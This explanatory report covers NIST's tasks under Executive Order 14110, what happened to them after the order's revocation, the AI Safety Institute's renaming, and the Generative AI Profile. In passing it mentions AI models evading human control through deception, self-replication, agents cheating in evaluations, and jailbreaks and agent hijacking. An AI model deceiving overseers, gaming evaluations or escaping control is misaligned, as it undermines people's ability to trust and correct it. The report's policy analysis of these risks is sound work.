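# NIST's frontier AI guidance under Executive Order 14110 and what became of it after the order was revoked

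## What Executive Order 14110 asked of NIST

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions in it across more than 50 federal entities, on subjects including visas, biosecurity and the government's own use of chatbots. The order assigned much of the technical writing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to produce guidelines, plans and testing tools, most of them within 270 days. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

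### A measurement agency with no power to regulate

NIST was founded in 1901 and is part of the Department of Commerce. It describes itself as a "non-regulatory" agency that works on measurement science, standards and technology. It is the national metrology institute, and under a 1995 law it coordinates the government's work on technical standards with the private sector's. According to the Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*, NIST does not control what other agencies do about standards. It has no control over AI companies either, so ignoring a NIST guideline on AI is not in itself illegal.

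An executive order could not change that on its own. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a president's order has legal effect only where it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) adds that an order cannot draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, and that a later president can generally undo it.

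Biden cited statutes for the parts of the order meant to bind companies. Section 4.2 cites the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the government, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for its provisions on cloud providers. Section 4.1, which contains most of NIST's work, cites no such statute. It is a presidential instruction to a cabinet secretary, and the resulting guidance is advisory.

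NIST itself could only offer advice, but the order set out two ways for other parts of the government to make some of that advice mandatory. Both used the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that NIST had published in January 2023. Under section 10.1, the White House budget office was to set minimum practices for federal agencies, drawing partly on the AI RMF. Under section 4.3, the Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, after which senior White House officials would coordinate steps to make those guidelines, or appropriate parts of them, mandatory.

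The AI RMF divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, culture and lines of responsibility. *Map* means working out the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there. *Measure* means testing for those risks and tracking them, and *manage* means prioritising them and dealing with them. NIST wrote the framework for any organisation and any kind of AI. It did not separately address generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, and NIST's first task under the order was to fill that gap.

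### Dual-use foundation models and red-teaming

Several of the tasks depend on a term that the drafters defined in section 3(k). In the text printed as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model has five elements:

- Its developers trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of raw data and does not depend on labels that people supply.
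- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition gives three examples of such a risk, introduced by "such as", so other risks could also qualify. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

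A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous capabilities. The definition also covers models that could be easily modified to have such capabilities, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon still qualifies if someone could readily train the refusals out of it. Section 4.6 of the order names the removal of safeguards as a risk when a developer posts a model's weights (its trained parameters) on the internet.

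The definition doesn't specify what counts as "high levels of performance". It also excludes small, specialised models, however dangerous, because they have too few parameters and too narrow a range of uses. The order covers some of these models elsewhere, through a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes dual-use models even more loosely, as those that people can use for either beneficial or harmful purposes, which includes nearly every capable system.

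Determining whether a given model meets the fifth element requires testing, which the order mainly called "AI red-teaming". Section 3(d) defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Dedicated "red teams" usually do this by acting as adversaries. They look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks from misuse. Under the definition, this work is "often" done in a controlled environment and in cooperation with the developer, but it need not be. An outside group probing a public chatbot for bias would fit the definition, and so would a closed laboratory exercise on biological weapons. Guidelines for one would not help much with the other, so the broad definition left NIST a good deal to decide.

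### The tasks, clause by clause

Section 4.1(a)(i) required NIST to establish guidelines and best practices for developing and deploying safe AI, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". Companies and other interested parties develop such standards together, usually in a standards body. The guidelines and best practices had to include three items. Clause (A) called for a generative AI companion to the AI RMF. Clause (B) called for a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's set of practices for building software securely, covering both generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Clause (C) called for an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

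Section 4.1(a)(ii) required NIST to establish guidelines, including procedures and processes, that would enable developers to red-team their models before deployment. AI inside national security systems was exempt. Clause (A) also required NIST to coordinate or develop guidelines for assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. Clause (B) required it to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available. NIST treated the evaluation initiative, the red-teaming guidelines and the test environments as one body of work, and took public input on it until 2 February 2024.

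The task in section 4.4(b) concerned companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. The worry was that AI could make it much easier to misuse their products. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders, and NIST's part was to start working with industry on the technical detail:

- specifications for effective screening;
- best practices for managing databases of dangerous sequences, including who may see them;
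- technical guides for putting screening into effect;
- ways of checking that a provider conforms.

All of it was for the providers' "possible use".

Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. It called for a report to the White House on existing and potential methods for tracing where content comes from, labelling synthetic content (with watermarks, for instance) and detecting it. The report also had to cover how to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and how to test software for all these purposes. The section then called for public guidance on the tools.

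Section 9(b) required NIST to write guidelines for federal agencies, not AI developers, on judging how well a differential privacy guarantee works, including the common ways it fails in practice. Differential privacy is a mathematical technique that lets an organisation share facts about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about a single person in it. Vendors can promise it but provide little protection. Section 11(b) called for a plan for working with allies and standards bodies on AI standards. The plan was to be guided by the principles of the AI RMF and could cover terminology, data handling, verification and risk management.

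Harris and Jaikaran converted the deadlines in section 4 into calendar dates. The other dates below come from the same count of days.

| Clause | Task | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch of an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | 26 July 2024 |
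| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for AI red-teaming | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Guidelines for assessing and managing dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Testing environments | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start of work with industry on screening DNA synthesis orders | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.5(a) | Report on synthetic content | 26 June 2024 |
| 4.5(b) | Guidance on authenticating content and detecting synthetic content | 23 December 2024 (180 days after the report) |
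| 9(b) | Guidelines for evaluating differential-privacy guarantees | 29 October 2024 |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Tools to help agencies apply the minimum risk practices | 26 June 2024 (90 days after the budget office's guidance) |
| 11(b)(i) | Plan for global engagement on AI standards | 26 July 2024 |
| 11(b)(ii) | Report to the President on actions under that plan | 22 January 2025 (180 days after the plan) |

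The order set deadlines for NIST to *launch* the evaluation initiative and *initiate* the work on DNA screening, but none for finishing either. The task in the final row was due two days after the order was revoked.

### NIST's share and the department's

The order assigns duties to the Commerce Department in two ways. Sections 4.1(a), 4.4(b)(ii), 9(b) and 10.1(d)(i) direct the Secretary of Commerce to act "through the Director of" NIST, so that work was NIST's from the start. Sections 4.2, 4.5(a) and (b) and 11(b) assign duties to the Secretary, who could choose an office to carry them out. The department chose NIST for synthetic content and for standards abroad, and NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists the synthetic content report and the standards plan among NIST's responsibilities. A separate report on models with openly available weights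 went to another part of the department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

The department as a whole was also responsible for the reporting requirement for developers, the only duty here with legal force. Companies working on potential dual-use foundation models had to disclose, among other things, how those models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". That guidance was voluntary, but it would have determined the content of a compulsory report. The Secretary had to impose the requirement within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, while NIST had until late July to write the guidance. Until the guidance existed, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events,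 and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

### The AI Safety Institute and its consortium

The clauses that set these tasks do not mention the US AI Safety Institute, the body that became most closely associated with them. The administration announced the institute, which would sit inside NIST, on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The announcement coincided with the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, which Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and would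 support the department's duties under the order. In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer.

A consortium followed on 8 February 2024. NIST said it had more than 200 member organisations and assigned it part of the order's work on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarking. Shepardson (2024), in *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks*, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the members, along with banks such as JPMorgan Chase. By the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members. The firms whose models the guidelines would cover were therefore helping to write them. This is normal for consensus standards, but it is a reason not to expect such guidelines to go far beyond what those firms already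 do.

The institute shared the work with other NIST units. According to a one-page summary from October 2024, NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), the NIST AI Innovation Lab coordinated most of the documents, including the two companion resources and the standards plan. The institute's contribution was the draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. NIST's Materials Measurement Laboratory handled DNA screening.

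### The release of 26 July 2024

On the 270th day, NIST released five products. Three were final versions of documents it had issued as drafts on 29 April: the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion to the AI RMF; the secure development profile (SP 800-218A), a companion to the SSDF; and the plan for global engagement on standards (AI 100-5). The other two were new to the public. One was the AI Safety Institute's draft on managing misuse risk (AI 800-1), whose practices NIST called voluntary. The other was Dioptra, a free software package for measuring how attacks degrade an AI model's performance, which NIST offered in response to the clause on testing environments.

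The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), issued the same day, reported that agencies had completed all of the order's 270-day actions on schedule. That is plainly right for the three final documents, but the misuse guidance counts as "completed" only on a generous reading, because the order had called on NIST to "establish" guidelines and the institute had published only a first draft of them, with comments open until 9 September.

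## What the January 2025 revocation changed

NIST finished three documents under the order in July 2024 and a fourth, a report on synthetic content, that November. Its guidance on misuse risk was still a draft when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instructions that had led NIST to write the five documents, but it did not withdraw the documents themselves.

### Two orders in four days

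Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later order by Trump. On 17 March he notified the Speaker of the House of the revocation in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The letter cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Biden had used for the 2023 order's provisions on cloud providers.

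That left open what agencies should do with work they had already finished. Trump addressed this on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Section 5 required three White House advisers (for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025). They had to identify any actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The head of the responsible agency would then "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose doing so. If this could not be done immediately, agencies had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

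The test was loose, because an action needed only to be possibly inconsistent with the policy, and almost any advice that might slow a product's release could count as an obstacle. But agencies had to act only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and only on what the reviewers identified, so a document the reviewers passed over stayed as it was.

### Why a published guideline did not lapse

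The 2023 order required NIST to write guidance, which NIST then published. The revocation on 20 January 2025 ended that requirement but did not withdraw the published guidance. Because the Generative AI Profile was voluntary, it had very little legal effect to begin with, and companies remained free to follow or ignore it.

Executive Order 14179, issued three days after the revocation, also implies that some actions taken under the 2023 order survived its revocation. It provides for agencies to suspend or revise such actions and for companies to receive exemptions in the meantime, which would have been unnecessary if the revocation had undone them all.

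NIST also had its own authority to publish. Congress wrote NIST's AI duties into the agency's basic statute, the NIST Act, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. They appear in the U.S. Code as section 278h-1 of title 15. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the 2020 law directs the agency to:

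- advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI;
- develop a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI systems;
- support technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias in training data and applications;
- consult companies, researchers and other interested groups.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added research on AI-enabled cybersecurity and creating testbeds to NIST's responsibilities. Two orders from Trump's first term, which Biden had not revoked, also gave NIST a role in AI policy. The February 2019 order called for a plan for federal work on AI standards, and NIST reflected the principles of the December 2020 order in the AI RMF.

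The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, confirmed that these duties outlasted the revocation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements of government-wide significance in force in July 2025. The 2023 order was no longer one of their sources, but the Commerce Department still had to support standards and guidelines for "safe and trustworthy AI" through NIST, and to develop and update a risk management framework.

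The 2020 law requires a risk management framework, so an administration can rewrite the AI RMF but can't drop it without Congress. No comparable provision requires a profile for generative AI or guidance on misuse, so NIST can withdraw those documents. The law may also change. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing that January, describes the hearing as preparation for a bill to reauthorise the law.

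### What did lapse

The revocation ended the order's deadlines, including the one for the report to the President on standards abroad, which had been due two days later. NIST could still finish its open drafts under its own authority, but no presidential order required it to.

The changes to other agencies' duties mattered more. The Department of Homeland Security no longer had to build the AI RMF into its guidelines for critical infrastructure, so the framework could no longer become binding by that route. The Commerce Department no longer had to require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models. The budget office's memos on agency use of AI remained in effect after the revocation, but Executive Order 14179 called for the office to revise them within 60 days, and it replaced them in April 2025.

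The AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order's clauses, so the Commerce Department could keep, rename or close it whether or not the order remained in force.

### A review without published results

The White House does not appear to have published what its reviewers found, and Executive Order 14179 did not require it to. GAO's chronology, which runs to July 2025, includes the budget office's new memos and an AI Action Plan among the results of the January order, but no list of actions that agencies had to suspend or revise. The lack of a list is only modest evidence, since GAO was cataloguing requirements, not auditing the review. The White House science office, whose head was one of the reviewers, also declined to meet GAO's auditors and sent written comments instead. In December 2025, Trump claimed "tremendous work" on removing barriers, including updates to "existing Federal regulatory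 frameworks", in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This general claim doesn't show what happened to any particular NIST document.

Nor has any notice come to light in which NIST formally withdrew a document written for the 2023 order. On its list of mandates, which it updated in March 2026, NIST marks the order itself "Rescinded 1/20/2025". That label is easy to misread as applying to the publications, which have their own status. Four situations need keeping apart:

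- *Withdrawn.* The publisher formally declares that a document is no longer its guidance. A copy may stay online for the record.
- *Superseded.* A newer document takes the older one's place, as the budget office's memos of April 2025 did with those of 2024.
- *Removed from a website.* A page or file disappears from its usual address. This makes a document harder to find, but does not in itself change its standing, and a reorganised website can have the same effect.
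- *Left as a draft.* The publisher neither finishes the document nor disowns it. The misuse-risk guidance reached a second public draft and stopped there.

One report on NIST's testing fits none of these, because NIST never published it.

NIST left much of the old material in place. Its website still lists the institute's announcement of the second misuse draft and still has the release announcing the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that tests AI models for national-security risks. NIST added a note to the release saying that the institute had since become a different body and that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. At least one of the institute's projects therefore continued after the order was revoked and the institute's name changed.

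### What the AI Action Plan gave NIST to do

Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House published it on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with three parts on speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. In slides dated 27 March 2026 for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, over 25 of which name the agency. The slides also give NIST's progress on many of them.

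| Recommended action | Progress reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI | Tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents; research on how agents cheat in evaluations; a publication on statistical models (AI 800-3) |
| Build and maintain evaluations related to national security | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, coordinated through the TRAINS Taskforce |
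| Evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Reports on DeepSeek's models |
| Publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems | Draft practices for automated evaluations (AI 800-2), open for comment until 31 March |
| Consider turning a deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline and benchmark | First set of tools and data planned for September 2026 |
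| Create standards for high-security AI data centres | Workshop, gap analysis and baseline standard planned |
| Revise the AI RMF | Still to come |
| Convene the AI consortium to develop new measurement methods | A "re-envisioned" consortium still to come |

NIST's list of mandates also includes interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), the control and robustness of AI systems, incident response and biosecurity.

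Much of this continues work that Biden had ordered. The 2023 order also called for evaluations of cyber and biological capabilities, methods of detecting synthetic content and work on international standards. The tests for Communist Party talking points are new, and so is the emphasis on promoting adoption. The instructions in Trump's plan are also weaker. Biden ordered NIST to "establish" guidelines within 270 days, while the plan recommends actions, and on deepfakes recommends only that NIST "consider" one. NIST still had a full programme of AI work after the revocation, but none of the actions on its slides calls for finishing the misuse-risk guidance or the red-teaming guidelines for developers.

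### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. He presented the change as a break with the past, complaining in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

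CAISI's mission changed less than the rhetoric suggested. It stayed inside NIST and would still help write guidelines, work with industry on voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. The department made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, and added two tasks with a more competitive purpose: assessing rivals' AI systems, including for hidden "backdoors", and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

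Lutnick described the risks more narrowly than Biden had. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", while Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and models that evade human control. The words "such as" leave room for these other risks, and CAISI's research on agents that cheat in evaluations comes close to studying models that evade human control. But this mission gave CAISI less reason to complete guidance organised around Biden's definition.

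In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. NIST said in its announcement that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. That month, the institute's consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This makes it hard to judge how much work the change interrupted.

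CAISI's leadership changed more than its mission. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation and appointed Raman, who headed the department's office overseeing CAISI, as acting director.

### The "super intelligence" order and the move to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents. NIST's unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

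NIST does not seem to have announced that change, but the date falls within a narrow window. The agency retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* and last edited it on 30 September, the day after the order. By 12 October, news reports were calling the unit CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's June 2025 mission statement almost word for word, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and the agency's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". The second renaming therefore did not substantively change the unit's stated functions.

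Earlier documents can keep their wording. Under section 2(b) of the order, whose full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, nothing requires "the alteration of previously issued regulations, Presidential actions, contracts, grants, or other historical documents". The section does not name guidelines, but NIST's 2024 publications fit most naturally under "other historical documents". The section does not forbid changes either, and a revised AI RMF would be a new document, subject to the new vocabulary.

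The order also does not change NIST's statutory authority. Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as anything the 2020 law covers as "artificial intelligence", so the terms have the same scope for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition. In a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, the expected near-term effects are mostly administrative, with more serious difficulties if Congress adopts a definition that differs from those in existing contracts, industry standards and state laws.

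The unit may also be losing some of its leaders. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the unit six months earlier. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. Neither the White House nor the department could be reached for comment at the time. The report concerned only those three officials, and NIST has since issued guidance in CAISSI's name on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

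## The Generative AI Profile

The first task the 2023 order gave NIST was to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published the final version in July 2024 as AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST, 2024). In NIST's usage, a profile applies the general framework to a particular setting, application or technology. NIST wrote this one for any organisation that develops or uses generative AI, from a bank with a licensed chatbot to a company training a frontier model.

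### Twelve risks and 212 actions

The profile first describes 12 risks that NIST considers unique to generative AI or made worse by it. Tables of suggested actions for managing those risks take up most of the remaining pages. NIST put the number of actions at "just over 200", and a count of those in the tables gives 212: 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage.

Each action's number shows which subcategory of the AI RMF it belongs to. The subcategories are short statements of good practice under the framework's four functions. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3, which concerns how much risk management an organisation needs, given the risk it will tolerate. NIST lists the risks that each action addresses next to it. The actions cover only 49 of the subcategories, and NIST notes that not every action is relevant to every organisation.

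| Risk | What it covers | One of the suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Involve national security professionals where a system may raise such risks (GV-2.1-004) |
| Confabulation | Confident but false output, often called "hallucination" | Check the sources and citations in a system's answers (MS-2.5-003) |
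| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, hate speech, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Re-evaluate the safety features of fine-tuned models when risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance (MS-2.6-003) |
| Data Privacy | Leaking personal information, or inferring it from scattered sources | Look for personal data in generated output (MP-4.1-009) |
| Environmental Impacts | The energy and other resources needed to train and run models | Measure or estimate energy and water use (MS-2.12-003) |
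| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Stereotyped output, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform | Check how much of the training data is synthetic (MS-2.11-005) |
| Human-AI Configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it needlessly, treating it as human or becoming attached to it | Track human images and mentions of feelings in the interface (MS-2.5-004) |
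| Information Integrity | False or misleading content at scale, whether deliberate or accidental | Measure how reliably watermarks and similar methods work (MS-2.7-005) |
| Information Security | Help for cyberattackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Verify that fine-tuning has not weakened security controls (MS-2.7-008) |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets | Set up a process for answering infringement claims (MP-4.1-002) |
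| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent | Filter content to block such images (MG-3.2-005) |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Outside data, models and software that a company cannot trace or has not vetted | Re-evaluate models built on another company's model (MP-4.1-007) |

NIST spread the actions unevenly across risks. Information integrity appears beside 73 actions, CBRN beside 31 and environmental impacts beside only four. These counts reflect how NIST wrote the profile more than how serious it thought each risk was. NIST's *Generative AI* (2023) explains that the agency combined responses to a public request for information with the output of a working group, which had more than 2,500 members according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The group covered only four topics: governance,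 testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and "content provenance", or records of where content came from. NIST filed much of the provenance work under information integrity.

### One chatbot and one risk

Suppose a health insurer licenses a language model for a chatbot that answers members' questions about their cover. The chatbot is connected to the insurer's plan documents so it can look up the relevant passage before answering. A member asks about physiotherapy after a knee operation. The chatbot replies that the plan pays for 20 sessions and cites a clause, but the clause allows only eight. The citation makes this confabulation more convincing.

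The insurer's work begins under *govern*, before it has built anything. GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum performance thresholds as part of the decision whether to launch. The insurer might launch the chatbot only if it misstates a benefit in no more than one of every 200 test questions (an invented figure, since NIST suggests none). The insurer would also explain the system to members before they start using it (GV-5.1-002) and set a schedule for reviewing how it measures errors (GV-4.1-001).

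*Map* has no actions with the confabulation tag. The closest are MP-2.3-001, on comparing output with answers known to be correct, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking. NIST tagged both for information integrity. When it published the draft, NIST planned an online version that would let organisations search the actions by risk. An insurer searching for "confabulation" would miss MP-2.3-001, the step in which its claims staff write the correct answers for comparison.

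Most of the testing comes under *measure*. The insurer compares candidate models on standard benchmarks (MS-2.3-001), checks the developer's claims with empirically validated methods (MS-2.3-002), and avoids judging the system by a few good demonstrations (MS-2.5-001). MS-2.5-003, on verifying citations, is most likely to catch the physiotherapy mistake, since a reviewer would open the cited clause and read it. Under MS-2.13-001, the insurer checks whether its metric captures what matters. A simple error rate would count a wrong office address the same as a wrong benefit. MS-4.2-002 calls for evaluation in real-world conditions, where members ask vaguer questions than those in the test set.

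Once the chatbot is live, the insurer turns to *manage*. It monitors for confabulations (MG-4.1-002), looks for cases where the model fails (MG-4.1-004) and logs errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002). If performance falls outside the limits the insurer set at the start, MG-3.2-009 suggests retraining or decommissioning the model. An insurer that only licenses the model probably can't retrain it, so it would switch models or take the chatbot down.

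This is a sensible sequence, and a company that had never managed such a system would learn a lot from it. But it all depends on the threshold the insurer chose for itself. A competitor could follow the same actions, accept one error in 20, and claim just as fairly to have used the profile.

### How the draft became the final version

The April 2024 draft, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), was much longer. The Commerce Department and the law firm Hogan Lovells both reported more than 400 actions. The department's press release gave the number of risks as 13, but Hogan Lovells counted 12, which matches the draft's own list. By July NIST had cut the number of actions roughly in half and retitled the section from "Actions" to "Suggested Actions".

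NIST did not explain each change in the final version, but its request for comments on the draft suggests a reason for the cut. NIST asked whether some actions "could be combined, condensed, or further categorized". It also asked whether to sort the risks into groups, and answered that question in a footnote to the final version. The footnote offers a possible grouping into technical failures, misuse by people and effects on society, and lets organisations use another.

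The list still has 12 risks, but NIST redrew some of them:

- "CBRN Information" became "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and the definition gained a reference to design capabilities.
- Hate speech moved out of "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and into the entry on dangerous and violent content. The original entry became "Harmful Bias or Homogenization".
- NIST had described confabulation as "not an inherent flaw" of language models. The final version calls it "a natural result of the way generative models are designed".
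- Human-AI Configuration lost its references to misaligned goals and to "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems".

The last of these matters most for frontier models. NIST also added a sentence to its overview of the risks, limiting the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and excluding "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". NIST may have dropped deceptive behaviour under that rule, although it didn't say so. The final profile has no entry for models that evade human control, one of the three dangers the 2023 order named when it defined dual-use foundation models.

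A reasonable defence of this is that NIST is a measurement agency, and in mid-2024 it had far more evidence on false citations than on models that resist oversight. But it did not apply the rule consistently. In its CBRN entry, which begins "In the future", NIST concedes that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond the tools of the time. If that serious but still uncertain danger could stay on the list, it is hard to see why resistance to oversight had to be removed, especially when the order had named it.

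### What it offers a frontier developer

NIST's assessment of CBRN risk in 2024 was fairly reassuring. Citing research including work by OpenAI and RAND, NIST reported that language models gave "minimal assistance" with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides. Anyone making or using such a weapon would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST was more wary of chemical and biological design tools, specialised models trained on scientific data, because they might help someone design a new harmful agent. These tools are an awkward fit for the profile, which mostly uses "generative AI" to mean general-purpose foundation models.

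NIST limited the finding on language models to the time of the studies. It has not updated the passage since, so the passage is not an assessment of the models of 2026.

Several of the suggested actions are demanding, at least on paper:

- Before developing highly capable models, write a plan for periodically testing whether they could misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities, and a policy for responding to the results (GV-1.3-003).
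- Make a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk" (GV-1.3-007).
- Protect whistleblowers who report a specific and well-substantiated danger to public safety (GV-2.1-005).
- Support oversight with independent evaluations, in proportion to the risks (GV-3.2-001).
- Take "reasonable measures" to find CBRN information in training data and, where appropriate, remove it (MG-3.1-004).

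NIST does not specify which test result should trigger the plan to halt. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but provides no method for estimating either for a biological attack. GV-1.3-006 comes closest to setting a criterion. It counts a risk as unacceptable where, among other cases, "large-scale risks could occur". Depending on how one reads "could", that describes every frontier model or almost none. The developer makes that judgement and also decides what "periodically" means.

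NIST is more candid about how little anyone knew in an appendix on testing before deployment than in the action tables. It says existing testing methods could be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use. Passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model is reliable in that profession, and attempts to "jailbreak" a model (to get around its restrictions with clever prompts) may not assess its reliability systematically. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, partly because small changes in a prompt can change the output.

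NIST suggests adding what it calls structured public feedback, which includes focus groups and surveys, field tests that imitate deployment conditions, and AI red-teaming. It describes four kinds of red team: members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, and people working with an AI system that generates attacks. Under MS-1.3-003, the people who carry out these exercises should not also be developing the model.

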